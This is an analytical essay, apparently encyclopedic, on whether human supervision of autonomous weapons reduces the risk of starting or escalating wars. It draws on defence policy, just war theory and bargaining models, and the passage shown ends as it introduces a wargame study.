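# Whether human supervision makes autonomous weapons safe from triggering or escalating conflict

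## What human supervision covers, and where a war can start

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have used some for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. One worry about their wider use is that they could start a war or make a small one larger. Governments commonly respond by promising that a human will supervise them. In June 2026, for instance, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report. How much such supervision reduces the risk depends on which decisions the supervisor makes and which decisions lead to war.

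### Weapons, drones and targeting software

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how American forces develop and use such weapons. The definition depends on who or what selects the target. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further input is autonomous even if an operator watches it throughout and can override it.

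Most armed drones of the past two decades are not autonomous weapons. They are merely uncrewed, meaning nobody is aboard. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that the drones then in the news had relatively little automation and that a remote pilot controlled every use of weapons. Being uncrewed and being autonomous matter for different reasons. If leaders take more risks because no pilot can die, they will do so with remotely piloted drones as much as with autonomous ones. The risk that a machine will mistake a bus for a missile launcher and fire comes from autonomy, whether or not anyone is aboard.

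A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. A well-known example is Israel's Lavender, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Officers authorised the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes operators who often served as little more than a rubber stamp. This is nominal control, in which a human formally approves or supervises attacks but has little real influence on them.

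The boundary between the software and the weapon is in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the munition, when the program that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets may be making the lethal choice. It calls for the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any such program that can select and attack targets without an operator. Horowitz and Scharre had already read "weapon system" to include the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links along with the munition. On their reading, software that picks targets and sends drones at them without human approval is already part of an autonomous weapon, even if each drone can do little alone.

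### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a human approves. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, has reportedly worked this way in the field, with the drone identifying a possible target and an operator making the final decision to attack or abort. This account comes from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, described in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

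A weapon with a human on the loop attacks by itself unless that person stops it. The American Patriot air-defence missile system can run in this mode. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases against missiles, rockets and aircraft, which may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. People control these systems by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch them on, and watching them and switching them off if the situation changes.

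When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys them without human approval. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian drone from 2025, in similar terms.

A human in the loop can approve more than one target at once, and the situation can change after the approval. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, roughly its equivalent of having a human in the loop, if the operator has selected either an individual target or a "specific target group". One particular formation of enemy tanks would count as such a group, but a model of tank is too general. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves launching a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the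 tanks have scattered for cover. The department's directive doesn't make clear whether the commander's approval still covers each tank that the drones now hunt separately.

The same weapon can move between the three positions because the position depends on orders and settings as well as hardware. Anduril marketed the Altius with an "operator on the loop". The drone can carry out the whole mission by itself, and the requirement for human approval came from its design settings and the procedures for using it. Jamming can also change the position by cutting the radio link. A supervisor who was on the loop is then out of it until the link returns, unless the weapon is designed to stop when the link fails. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out the strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. However, a 2021 UN report described the drone attacking in Libya without a data connection,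 and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

Governments can also shift the position. US policy has never required a human in the loop, a point Horowitz (2025) made in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* to correct officials and commentators who kept citing such a requirement. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to the same NDTV report that carried the official's assurance. A promise to keep someone in the loop is therefore a promise about current policy, and a government can withdraw it without altering the weapon. A rival looking at the weapon from outside could not tell that the policy had changed.

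Having a person in the loop also guarantees little by itself. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and whose button fires a weapon. This person approves each shot but has no real control over the attack. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of control this person lacks, in a 2013 paper on British policy. It set three requirements: the people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects; a human must take a positive action to start the attack; and those people must answer for the outcome. Broadly, people have meaningful control when they understand the weapon and the situation well enough, and have enough time and authority, to determine what it attacks. States negotiating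 over a treaty, among others, still dispute how much is enough. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that the word "meaningful" is loose enough to cover both a person with a hand on the trigger and an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier.

### How wars start and how they grow

Initiation is the first use of force in a dispute. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or geographical scope of a conflict. Strategists often picture intensity as a ladder, and *Back to the Brink*, by the Hague research centre HCSS, calls movement up it vertical escalation. Horizontal escalation is the spread of a conflict to a new place, period of time or domain, such as from land to sea. HCSS adds that escalation reinforces itself, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in its own right, even if the original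 stakes were small.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 book by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state means to intensify or widen the conflict. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. For example, it might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft, and the rival might conclude that an attack on its capital is coming. Accidental escalation follows from an attack that nobody in authority intended, such as a missile strike on the wrong ship.

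Safeguards on weapons mostly address accidents. The Department of Defense wants its weapons designed to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements," which it defines as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. An attack that hits exactly the target its commander chose is not an unintended engagement, even if a rival goes to war over it.

### Five decisions on the way to war

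A war can begin or grow at any of five points.

1. A leader decides to use force, or to send armed forces somewhere with permission to use it.
2. Commanders set the mission's limits: where a weapon may go, for how long, what it may attack and who can stop it.
3. Someone approves an engagement, which is a single attack on a target or group of targets, or lets a weapon go ahead with one.
4. The rival interprets what has happened and responds.
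5. The first state answers its own losses.

A side that suffers losses may decide to use force in response, which restarts the sequence at a higher level of violence.

People normally supervise weapons by setting limits in advance and by approving or stopping engagements. With the defensive systems in those 30 or more countries, people write the firing rules and choose when to activate the system, then watch it and intervene if needed. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon by the operator's ability to "intervene and terminate engagements". Article 36's requirements also concern attacks that someone is already planning. In Horowitz and Scharre's example of a squad storming a building, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier decides whether to fire. They find all of these decisions significant for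 control, but each comes after a government has decided to fight.

Sometimes the same person decides to use force and approves the engagement, as when a president personally approves a strike. An operator's prompt, accurate report of what happened may also help leaders explain a mistake to the rival before it retaliates, but the leaders, not the operator, decide how to respond.

MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that few conflicts have started without policymakers' authorisation. If so, most wars have started with a decision in which someone supervising a weapon has no say. But people did the firing in nearly all of these wars, so the historical record is weak evidence about how often autonomous weapons would attack by mistake. The essay also grants that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis. Even if an accidental attack does not itself amount to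 a war, it can give leaders on either side a reason to start one.

### A drone patrol on a disputed border

Suppose two states claim the same strip of hills. After someone fires on one of the first state's border posts, that state sends four armed drones to patrol the border. The drones can select and attack targets themselves. An operator at a base forty kilometres to the rear watches their video and has fifteen seconds to cancel any attack, so the human is "on the loop".

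The leader could have protested or sent infantry but chose the patrol. The operator had no part in that choice and learned of it through an order.

Commanders then set the limits. They may keep the drones on their own side of the line or let them cross it by two kilometres. They may permit attacks on any armed vehicle, or only on a rocket launcher that is firing. They also decide whether a drone that loses its radio link returns home or carries on. These choices determine much of what the operator will later see on the screen.

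On the third night, a drone classifies a truck as a rocket launcher and starts a countdown to attack. The operator, looking at a blurred heat image, can cancel the attack or let it proceed. With a human in the loop, the drone would have waited for the operator's approval. In both cases the operator is deciding whether to attack a truck, and probably doesn't know whether the neighbour's army is on alert or whether talks are due to open in the morning.

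The drone destroys the truck and kills five people. The neighbour's government has to decide what the attack meant, but it cannot see into the control room, and it cannot tell from the wreck whether the cause was an approved strike, a missed countdown or a software error. It might protest, shoot down the drones or shell the base that controls them.

If the neighbour shoots down two drones, the patrolling state loses equipment but no people. Its leader can write the drones off, replace them or bomb the battery that hit them. If the neighbour had instead shelled the base and killed the operator, the leader would face a similar choice but would also have to respond to a death. The operator's ability to cancel a drone's attack does not help the leader make that choice.

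The strike on the truck could be any of the three kinds of escalation. If the truck was a launcher and the leader wanted to destroy one to drive the neighbour back, the escalation was deliberate, and an operator who let the countdown run was carrying out the policy. If it was a launcher but the neighbour mistook its loss for the start of an invasion and mobilised, the escalation was inadvertent, and the operator could have prevented it only by foreseeing a reaction that the leader and the commanders had not. If the truck was carrying road workers, the escalation was accidental, and an attentive operator with a clear picture could have stopped it if fifteen seconds were enough.

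## Why fewer casualties could make leaders readier to use force

In the border example, the first state's leader could have sent infantry but chose four drones. A leader with only infantry to send might have settled for a protest. Many critics of robotic weapons argue that a government will fight more readily if it can do so without risking its own people. If they are right, part of the danger arises when a leader decides to use force, before anyone supervising a weapon has anything to approve.

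### From fewer deaths to more wars

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in four steps, any of which might not hold. Machines take over many of the jobs that soldiers do in combat, so fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. An offensive war then does its leaders less political damage, so they start or widen wars more often.

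The replacement of soldiers by machines is still largely a forecast. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to the Replicator programme, under which the Pentagon promised in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous weapons within two years. They also cite the Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft whose maker quotes a price of $2 million to $5 million, less than some missiles cost. But in 2024 they judged that autonomous weapons were not yet central to any country's defence, though they thought this might change within five to ten years. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, notes that armies have long tried to replace soldiers with machines and have only partly succeeded, because combat requires so many human judgements on the spot.

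A machine that replaces a soldier spares that soldier, but the enemy may kill other people instead. Gartzke, a political scientist, expects that an army unable to reach its opponent's soldiers will attack the opponent's leaders, allies and civilians. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise expect more terrorism and assassination. The total losses of the side using the machines may therefore fall by less than its battlefield losses. Its leaders may still think mainly about the battlefield when deciding whether to fight.

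A leader who fights a war can lose support at home, such as votes or backing in parliament. *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019), from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, describes presidents as constrained by a public that reacts badly to battlefield deaths unless it sees the war as a matter of national survival. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that a battlefield with few soldiers has few witnesses, so the public and civilian leaders learn less about what happens there.

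Reducing expected casualties changes a leader's decision to use force only if the political gain was too small to justify the original losses but is large enough to justify the reduced ones. Suppose a leader rates the political gain from destroying a militant camp at 3 and the political damage from the deaths expected in a commando raid at 5. The leader leaves the camp alone. If drones cut the expected damage to 1, the leader attacks. Drones would not change the decision for a camp worth 8, which the leader would attack with either method, or for one worth 0.5, which the leader would ignore with either.

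Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that fewer casualties would reduce opposition at home when a strong state attacks a weak one. Between states of similar strength, they expect more low-intensity clashes, any of which could escalate. They accept that autonomous weapons may reduce soldiers' deaths in each war, but warn that more frequent wars could outweigh this benefit.

Critics often call this moral hazard, which means a readiness to take more risks because others bear the harm. The term fits only part of the effect, because a leader who loses a drone instead of a pilot has avoided a death without shifting it to anyone else. The moral hazard comes from the remaining harm that falls on others, including the people under attack, countries later drawn into the war, and the attacker's own civilians if the enemy turns on them.

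### What a perfect supervisor leaves unchanged

Suppose the operator forty kilometres behind the border never makes a mistake. The operator has clear video, plenty of time and full authority, and stops every attack that the commanders would not have wanted, so the road workers in the truck survive. But the patrol still risks none of the leader's soldiers, so it remains easier to order than an infantry deployment, and the operator has no say in whether the leader orders it.

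Similarly, Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the risk of war would grow as autonomous weapons improved, because better weapons can replace more soldiers. They think so even when they assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons meet basic standards of military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would.

Good supervision could even increase the risk of conflict. Civilian deaths hurt leaders politically, and a careful supervisor prevents some of them. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, suggests that the United States might become less reluctant to strike in other countries if its weapons caused less collateral damage. He wrote this for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. Promising that a human approves every attack may also calm domestic opposition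 that would otherwise restrain a leader. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that militaries and manufacturers already use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to reassure the public, even where the control is only nominal.

A requirement for human supervision can still make leaders less ready to use force, however well or badly the supervisor judges targets. If a person has to approve each attack, the state needs trained operators and working communications for all its weapons, which limits how many soldiers the machines can replace. Under water, for instance, remote control is often impossible because the sea blocks the signal. If supervisors have to work near the fighting rather than on another continent, the enemy can kill them, so the leader is risking lives again. For a similar reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues want human troops on the battlefield alongside the machines.

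Autonomy strengthens the argument that fewer casualties could make leaders readier to use force, because it lets a state operate more machines than it has pilots for, and use them in more places.

### Asaro's voters and Roff's second round

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2008 that when a democracy's citizens disagree about a war, their government has to win them over, and its estimate of how many of them will die is central to its case. Governments have therefore chosen relatively safe ways of fighting and invested in technology that protects their troops. Asaro feared that robotic soldiers "will make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war" (quoted in Blanchard and Taddeo, 2022, *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*). The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote in the same year that the body-bag count was one of the greatest restraints on military action.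 He meant a country's own dead, since leaders give less weight to deaths on the other side.

Asaro's reasoning depends on the public being able to punish its leaders. A dictator who can already ignore soldiers' families has less to gain politically from replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons.

Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, asked whether a state may go to war at all if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons. She applied the proportionality principle from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is permissible and how armies may fight it. The principle requires the good that a war achieves to at least equal the harm it does. Roff chose a case that favours the weapons, in which a state faces an unjust attack and can defend itself entirely with machines. The state expects to lose nobody, and the harm falls mostly on the aggressor,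 so fighting looks proportionate.

Roff objects that this treats the war as a single round. If the machines fail, the defender has to send soldiers after all or give up, and by then the enemy has changed its behaviour in response to the first round. A government should therefore add up the benefits (b) and harms (h) of every round:

P = (b₁ − h₁) + (b₂ − h₂) + …

The war is proportionate only if P, its total net benefit, is zero or more. Suppose the first, bloodless round brings a net benefit of 4 and the later rounds bring a net harm of 6. The total is −2, so the state should not fight, but a leader who looks only at the first round will think it should.

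Roff expects the later rounds to go badly because people attacked by machines may become more bitter and less willing to negotiate, and because other states will want the same weapons. She cites American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which critics say helped militants recruit. From this she concludes that even a clearly just war of defence would be disproportionate if a state planned to wage it with autonomous weapons.

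Roff's evidence doesn't fully support her conclusion. She calls her arguments conjectural, and her research on how hatred prevents settlements comes largely from civil wars. Wars between states end in negotiation more often. By a count she cites, 67 of 104 did so between 1816 and 1991. A reader can still accept her warning about rounds without accepting her conclusion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe leaders who really do face smaller losses when they start a war, whereas Roff's leader may also expect small losses and be wrong.

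### When cheap war leads to more war

Fewer casualties don't necessarily make war more likely, because the other side can give way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and war would on average leave state A with 60% of it. If each side also suffers losses equivalent to 10% of the territory, A comes out with 50% and state B with 30%. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50% and 70% leaves both better off than fighting would. If new weapons cut A's losses to 2%, A will insist on at least 58%, but both sides would still prefer any division between 58% and 70% to war.

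Fearon therefore asks why states ever fail to find the deal, and he gives two main answers. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to exaggerate both. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain, for example when one state is growing stronger and could demand more later.

A simple example of the first problem shows where weapons that reduce a state's losses make a difference. State A makes a single demand for territory, and state B must accept it or fight. The whole territory is worth 1 to each side. War would give A a share *p* of it on average. A's losses from war would be *a*, and B's would be *c*. Only B knows *c*. A knows only that it lies between 0 and *b*, with every value equally likely. B can't solve the problem by announcing *c*, because it would claim a low value even if the true value were high.

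1. A demands *p* + *d*, which is what it expects from war plus something extra, *d*.
2. B keeps 1 − *p* − *d* if it accepts and gets 1 − *p* − *c* if it fights. It fights whenever *c* is smaller than *d*, and the chance of that is *d*/*b*.
3. Measured against its share *p*, A gains *d* if B accepts and loses *a* if B fights. On average A gains *d*(1 − *d*/*b*) − *a*(*d*/*b*), which simplifies to *d*(*b* − *a* − *d*)/*b*.
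4. This average is zero when *d* is 0 and again when *d* is *b* − *a*, and it peaks halfway between. A's best extra demand is therefore (*b* − *a*)/2.
5. Putting that into *d*/*b* gives a chance of war of (1 − *a*/*b*)/2, as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. If *a* is as large as *b* or larger, A asks for nothing extra and B never fights.

| Who faces cheaper war | *a* | *b* | A's extra demand | Chance of war |
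|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting point) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 25% |
| A only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.175 | about 44% |
| Both, at a quarter of the old cost | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 25% |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10% |

In this example, the risk of war rises when war becomes less harmful only to A, the side making the demand. A then demands more because a refusal would hurt it less, and B refuses more often. If the harm to B falls in the same proportion, A knows that B is readier to fight and moderates its demand, and the risk returns to its original level. If only the harm to B falls, the risk drops.

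The result doesn't depend on the share *p*. A weapon that makes A stronger therefore lets it demand more of the territory without changing the chance of war, provided that both sides know how much stronger A has become. They may not know this if the weapon is new and untested, and disagreement about who would win can also lead to Fearon's problem.

The example supports the prediction that states with robotic armies will more often fight states without them. It gives less support to the prediction that equals will clash more often. If two rivals automate at the same pace, their expected losses fall together and the risk of war stays at 25%. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would need another reason, such as uncertainty about the weapons or unintended attacks, to expect war between such rivals to become more likely.

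The example also assumes that B can't make a counteroffer and that each state acts like a single person. One number, *b*, represents both B's losses from war and A's uncertainty about them, although in practice one could change without the other. The percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates for any real dispute.

### What past decisions show

Gartzke points out that every war so far has involved human combatants, so the evidence has to come from wars in which one side reduced the danger to its troops without removing it.

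Casualties have changed leaders' minds. Gartzke gives the example of Somalia, where President Clinton decided to withdraw after forces loyal to the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu in 1993. This suggests that deaths hurt leaders politically, but because Clinton was deciding whether to stay, it doesn't show how much the prospect of deaths had deterred earlier presidents from intervening.

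The Kosovo war of 1999 is a closer example of a decision to start a war. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from high altitude to reduce the danger to its crews. Blanchard and Taddeo cite critics who thought NATO had not exhausted the alternatives to war. They also cite Michael Walzer, a leading just war theorist, who thought NATO had shifted too much of the risk onto civilians. Both criticisms fit the claim that safer ways of fighting make leaders less patient with diplomacy. However, NATO used piloted aircraft, and got much of the political benefit of uncrewed weapons by flying them high.

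Drawing on the historian Lawrence Freedman, Blanchard and Taddeo also write that by the mid-1990s Western military planners hoped better information and more precise weapons would make wars short and almost free of casualties on their own side. These hopes were disappointed when Western forces faced urban insurgents in Iraq. Governments had judged a kind of war by its opening phase, which is the mistake that worries Roff.

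American drone operations in Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere are the closest example so far of the future that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe. According to Gartzke, such operations have crossed borders without official acknowledgement of a war, and technologically advanced states can now start or widen conflicts with little internal debate. He expects more of this as automation reduces the danger to their own side. It is hard to know whether, without drones, the United States would have done nothing or sent crewed aircraft or special forces to some of the same places. If officials tend to choose drones for missions they have already decided on, the number of strikes overstates how much having drones increased the use of force.

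Gartzke's predictions differ on whether automation will make conflict more frequent. He first expects conflict to become more frequent but less decisive, because the losing side can replace its machines and has little reason to give in. Later in the same article, he suggests that automation will mainly change where conflicts occur. Weaker states will concede disputes they now have no hope of winning, while stronger states will use force in places that previously did not seem worth the trouble. If so, drone strikes could become common while the total number of conflicts changes little.

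Isolating the effect would require comparing similar disputes in which leaders did and did not have an uncrewed option. A survey experiment could do this for public opinion by describing the same mission to two groups and changing only whether a crew is at risk. But respondents don't have to order the strike or answer for its results. A difference between the groups would support the claim that machines make force less politically risky, but wouldn't show whether leaders then use it more. Similarly, the cases from Somalia to Pakistan make it plausible that safer weapons tempt leaders to use force, especially in small operations against weak opponents, but can't show how many extra uses of force result.

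### National interests and body armour

A reader commenting on Aguirre's post argued that leaders go to war mainly over national interests. The reader saw little sign in history that more precise weapons make people much more willing to fight.

Leaders do fight over interests, but they also weigh an interest against the losses they expect from pursuing it. The militant camp in the earlier example was worth 3 throughout, and only the expected losses from attacking it changed. The objection that interests drive war is stronger where the interest is very large. Gartzke recalls that China used human-wave attacks in Korea to fight the most technologically advanced army of the day to a standstill, and fear of casualties did not stop it. FPRI likewise makes an exception for wars of national survival. Robotic weapons should therefore have the most effect on decisions about raids, interventions and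 border clashes, and the least on decisions about all-out war.

Aguirre replied that precision was not his main concern. He expected autonomous weapons to encourage wider conflict because attackers would risk less, physically and financially, and would be harder for victims to identify. He thought the American drone programme showed how much low risk matters, at least for violence short of war.

Another objection is that the same argument would count against body armour and long-range missiles, which also keep soldiers alive, yet few people want to abolish them for making war too tempting. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) recounts that the philosopher Bradley Strawser made a similar comparison in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. He placed them in a long line of weapons, from spears to planes, that have moved soldiers further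 from danger. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", commanders should not expose soldiers to dangers that the mission does not require.

Someone who thinks lower costs make war more likely can still accept the comparison with armour. In the bargaining example, armour that cut A's cost from 0.20 to 0.18 would raise the chance of war from 25% to 27.5%, while machines that cut it to 0.05 would raise the chance to about 44%. It is reasonable to accept the smaller increase to protect soldiers and still worry about the larger one. Strawser was also defending the use of drones in just wars, but they would reduce casualties for a leader planning an unjust war too.

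Gartzke thinks full automation would differ in kind from earlier advances in weapons. Those advances protected soldiers but still left some within the enemy's reach, so a state had to risk suffering harm in order to inflict it. With full automation, it could inflict harm without that risk. In the bargaining example, though, the chance of war rises steadily towards 50% as A's cost falls towards zero, with no jump at the end. Anyone who thinks that removing the last soldier makes a special difference needs a separate reason, perhaps that the public reacts very differently to one death than to none.

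The argument is weaker for long-range strikes, because a government that owns cruise missiles can already hit a distant building without endangering anyone on its own side. An autonomous drone that hits the same building adds little temptation. Autonomous machines would make more difference on the ground, where governments still have to send people to hold a town or search a house. Gartzke expects automation to benefit ground forces most. If so, leaders would gain freedom to act mostly from robots that can do the work of infantry, which is the least developed part of the forecast.

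### More wars with fewer deaths

In work sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence, Blanchard and Taddeo argue against using just war theory to condemn autonomous weapons for making war more likely. Under the theory, war must be a last resort. They argue that a leader who is tempted by robots to abandon diplomacy early has broken this rule, and that whether leaders will do so is an empirical question. They also accuse both critics and supporters of the weapons of confusing precision, which is a property of a weapon, with proportionality, which depends on what a whole war is for and what it destroys. An army can therefore fight a disproportionate war with very precise weapons.

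These are objections to a moral verdict. Even if they are right, the prediction that leaders will fight more often could still be true. Blanchard and Taddeo agree that the feared scenarios may happen, and that belief in precise, painless violence can help wars spread.

They have two further arguments that do concern the prediction. The first is that new weapons change what war is, so nobody can compare the number of wars before and after on equal terms. This seems too strong, since a researcher can count cross-border attacks without deciding which of them are wars. The second is harder to answer. Judging the weapons' overall effect would require forecasting a series of wars, each of which affects the length and severity of the next, and there is no reliable method for doing that. But the same uncertainty also undermines the claim that the weapons will save lives overall.

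Aguirre's critic cautiously argued in a comment that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more harm, because states might fight more often but kill fewer people overall if each conflict were less severe. The critic put current deaths in conflicts involving states at 87,000 a year. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades.

If each conflict killed a quarter fewer people, a figure assumed here for a rough estimate, the number of conflicts would have to grow by a third for total deaths to return to their old level. None of the historical cases shows whether such a large increase is likely.

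The total expected loss from war also doesn't show how that loss is divided. In the bargaining example, A's expected loss at the starting point is 0.05, which is the chance of war multiplied by what A would lose in one. B fights only when its losses from war would be smaller than A's extra demand, so those losses average half of that demand, and B's expected loss is about 0.013. Once A has little to lose from war, A's expected loss falls to about 0.022 and B's rises to about 0.038. The combined loss hardly changes, but B's part of it triples. This is moral hazard, because A takes a bigger gamble and B bears most of the added loss.

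Aguirre was more concerned about nuclear war. Based on existing estimates, he put the deaths from a large nuclear war at between 1 billion and 7 billion in its first year, and its probability over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between about 500,000 and 150 million. The commenter conceded that an increase of this size would outweigh the lives saved in smaller conflicts, but thought that assumption was too pessimistic.

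A much smaller increase would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. With the commenter's own middle values, 4 billion deaths and a probability of 10%, the probability would have to rise only to about 10.02%. With Aguirre's lowest values, it would have to rise from 0.5% to roughly 0.57%, a relative increase of about 13%. Nobody can measure changes this small, so the calculation can't settle whether the weapons do more harm than good. But it shows that their effect on the largest wars matters far more than the soldiers they save in small ones. The commenter came to accept that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered more than some of the direct effects.

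The commenter also asked how autonomous weapons could make escalation more dangerous while seeming safe to the governments that use them. One answer follows from Roff's distinction between rounds. The first strike may be safe for the side that launches it, which can tempt a leader to begin, but the danger comes when the rival responds. The commenter expected such incidents to escalate less often if fewer people died at the start, which would also make later rounds rarer.

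## Whether retaliation looks cheap to leaders

In the border example, the neighbour has lost five people and must decide whether to hit back. If it does, the state that sent the drones faces the same decision. A common worry is that both governments will find it too easy, because retaliation looks cheap when machines do the fighting. That can mean three different things:

- Striking back will cost us little, because we will risk only machines.
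- The rival's retaliation will cost us little, because it will hit only our machines.
- We have little need to retaliate, because we have lost only a machine.

Leaders have less to fear from continuing a fight if they expect to lose only machines, whether in their own strike or in the rival's reply, so either expectation makes war more likely. War is less likely when leaders have lost only a machine so far, because they have less reason to continue.

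Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons "lower the human costs associated with conflict initiation and escalation". Their argument about starting wars therefore also applies to each later decision to intensify one, including decisions to strike back.

Some military planning seems to assume that a rival will hit only machines, though few writers claim this outright. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, which draws on discussions with current and former American operators and policymakers, concludes that commanders often choose drones for risky missions because losing one has milder consequences. A commander who reasons this way assumes that the enemy will hit only the drone.

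Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, argues in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that states retaliate less when a rival shoots down their drones because "they're losing a machine but not a man or woman on board".

A simple rule shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a leader strikes back only if

V > C + R

where V is what the leader hopes to gain, such as deterring the next attack or satisfying an angry public. C is the loss the leader expects in carrying out the strike, and R is the loss the leader expects from the rival's reply. The numbers below are invented.

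| Situation | V | C | R | Strike back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival kills an aircrew; crewed aircraft would strike back | 8 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Rival destroys a drone; drones would strike back | 2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| The same, but the leader expects the rival to hit only drones | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Rival's drone kills people; drones would strike back | 8 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

A leader stands to lose less by striking back after the loss of a drone than after the loss of an aircrew, but also has much less to gain, and so does not retaliate. A leader who wrongly expects a mild reply does strike back. The rival's reply still inflicts a loss of 3, leaving the leader worse off by 2, which the leader learns only after attacking. The case for retaliation is strongest when a drone has killed people, because the leader has as much reason to strike back as after losing an aircrew and can do it with machines.

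### What a rival can hit besides machines

The clash between Israel and Iran in February 2018 is evidence against the belief that a rival will hit only machines. According to CSIS, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and that Israel said was armed. Israeli jets then attacked Iranian targets in Syria, including T-4, the air base that had launched the drone. Syrian missiles shot down one of the returning jets, an F-16, whose two crew members ejected and survived. Israel responded by attacking twelve Syrian and Iranian targets, mostly near Damascus.

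In CSIS's view, Israel went further than shooting down the drone because losing one drone would not hurt Iran enough to deter another incursion. The same reasoning applies to any cheap machine. The less its owner minds losing it, the less a rival achieves by destroying it, and the more reason the rival has to attack something the owner values more.

A rival without an air force to match Israel's could turn to the terrorism and assassination that Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect, or it could attack trade. After the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's trade in oil and natural gas. According to National Herald's *US strikes Iranian military sites after drone downing; Kuwait reports attacks*, analysts warned of food shortages because Gulf countries also supply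 about 30% of the fertiliser traded worldwide. Iran could have restricted shipping even if its enemies had fought entirely with machines.

Leaders may still believe that a rival's response will be mild. CSIS points out that since 2001 the United States has grown used to being the only side with long-endurance drones. A government with that experience could easily underestimate how a state with missiles and an air force would respond. This belief can lead leaders to start a war even if it is false, and they would discover the mistake only after the fighting had begun.

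There is little direct evidence of what leaders think. CSIS's participants discussed hypothetical scenarios, and most began by saying that they would respond to an attack on a drone just as they would to an attack on a crewed aircraft. This matches official American policy, which treats both as military aircraft. The participants described differences only as they talked further. If experienced officials are unsure how their own government would react to losing a drone, a foreign government deciding whether to shoot one down has even less basis for predicting the reaction.

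### Seven wargames about a lost aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) is the most direct test of whether losing a machine leads to restraint. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or with drones, and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. He ran the games at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017, according to his earlier article, *Game of Drones* (2019).

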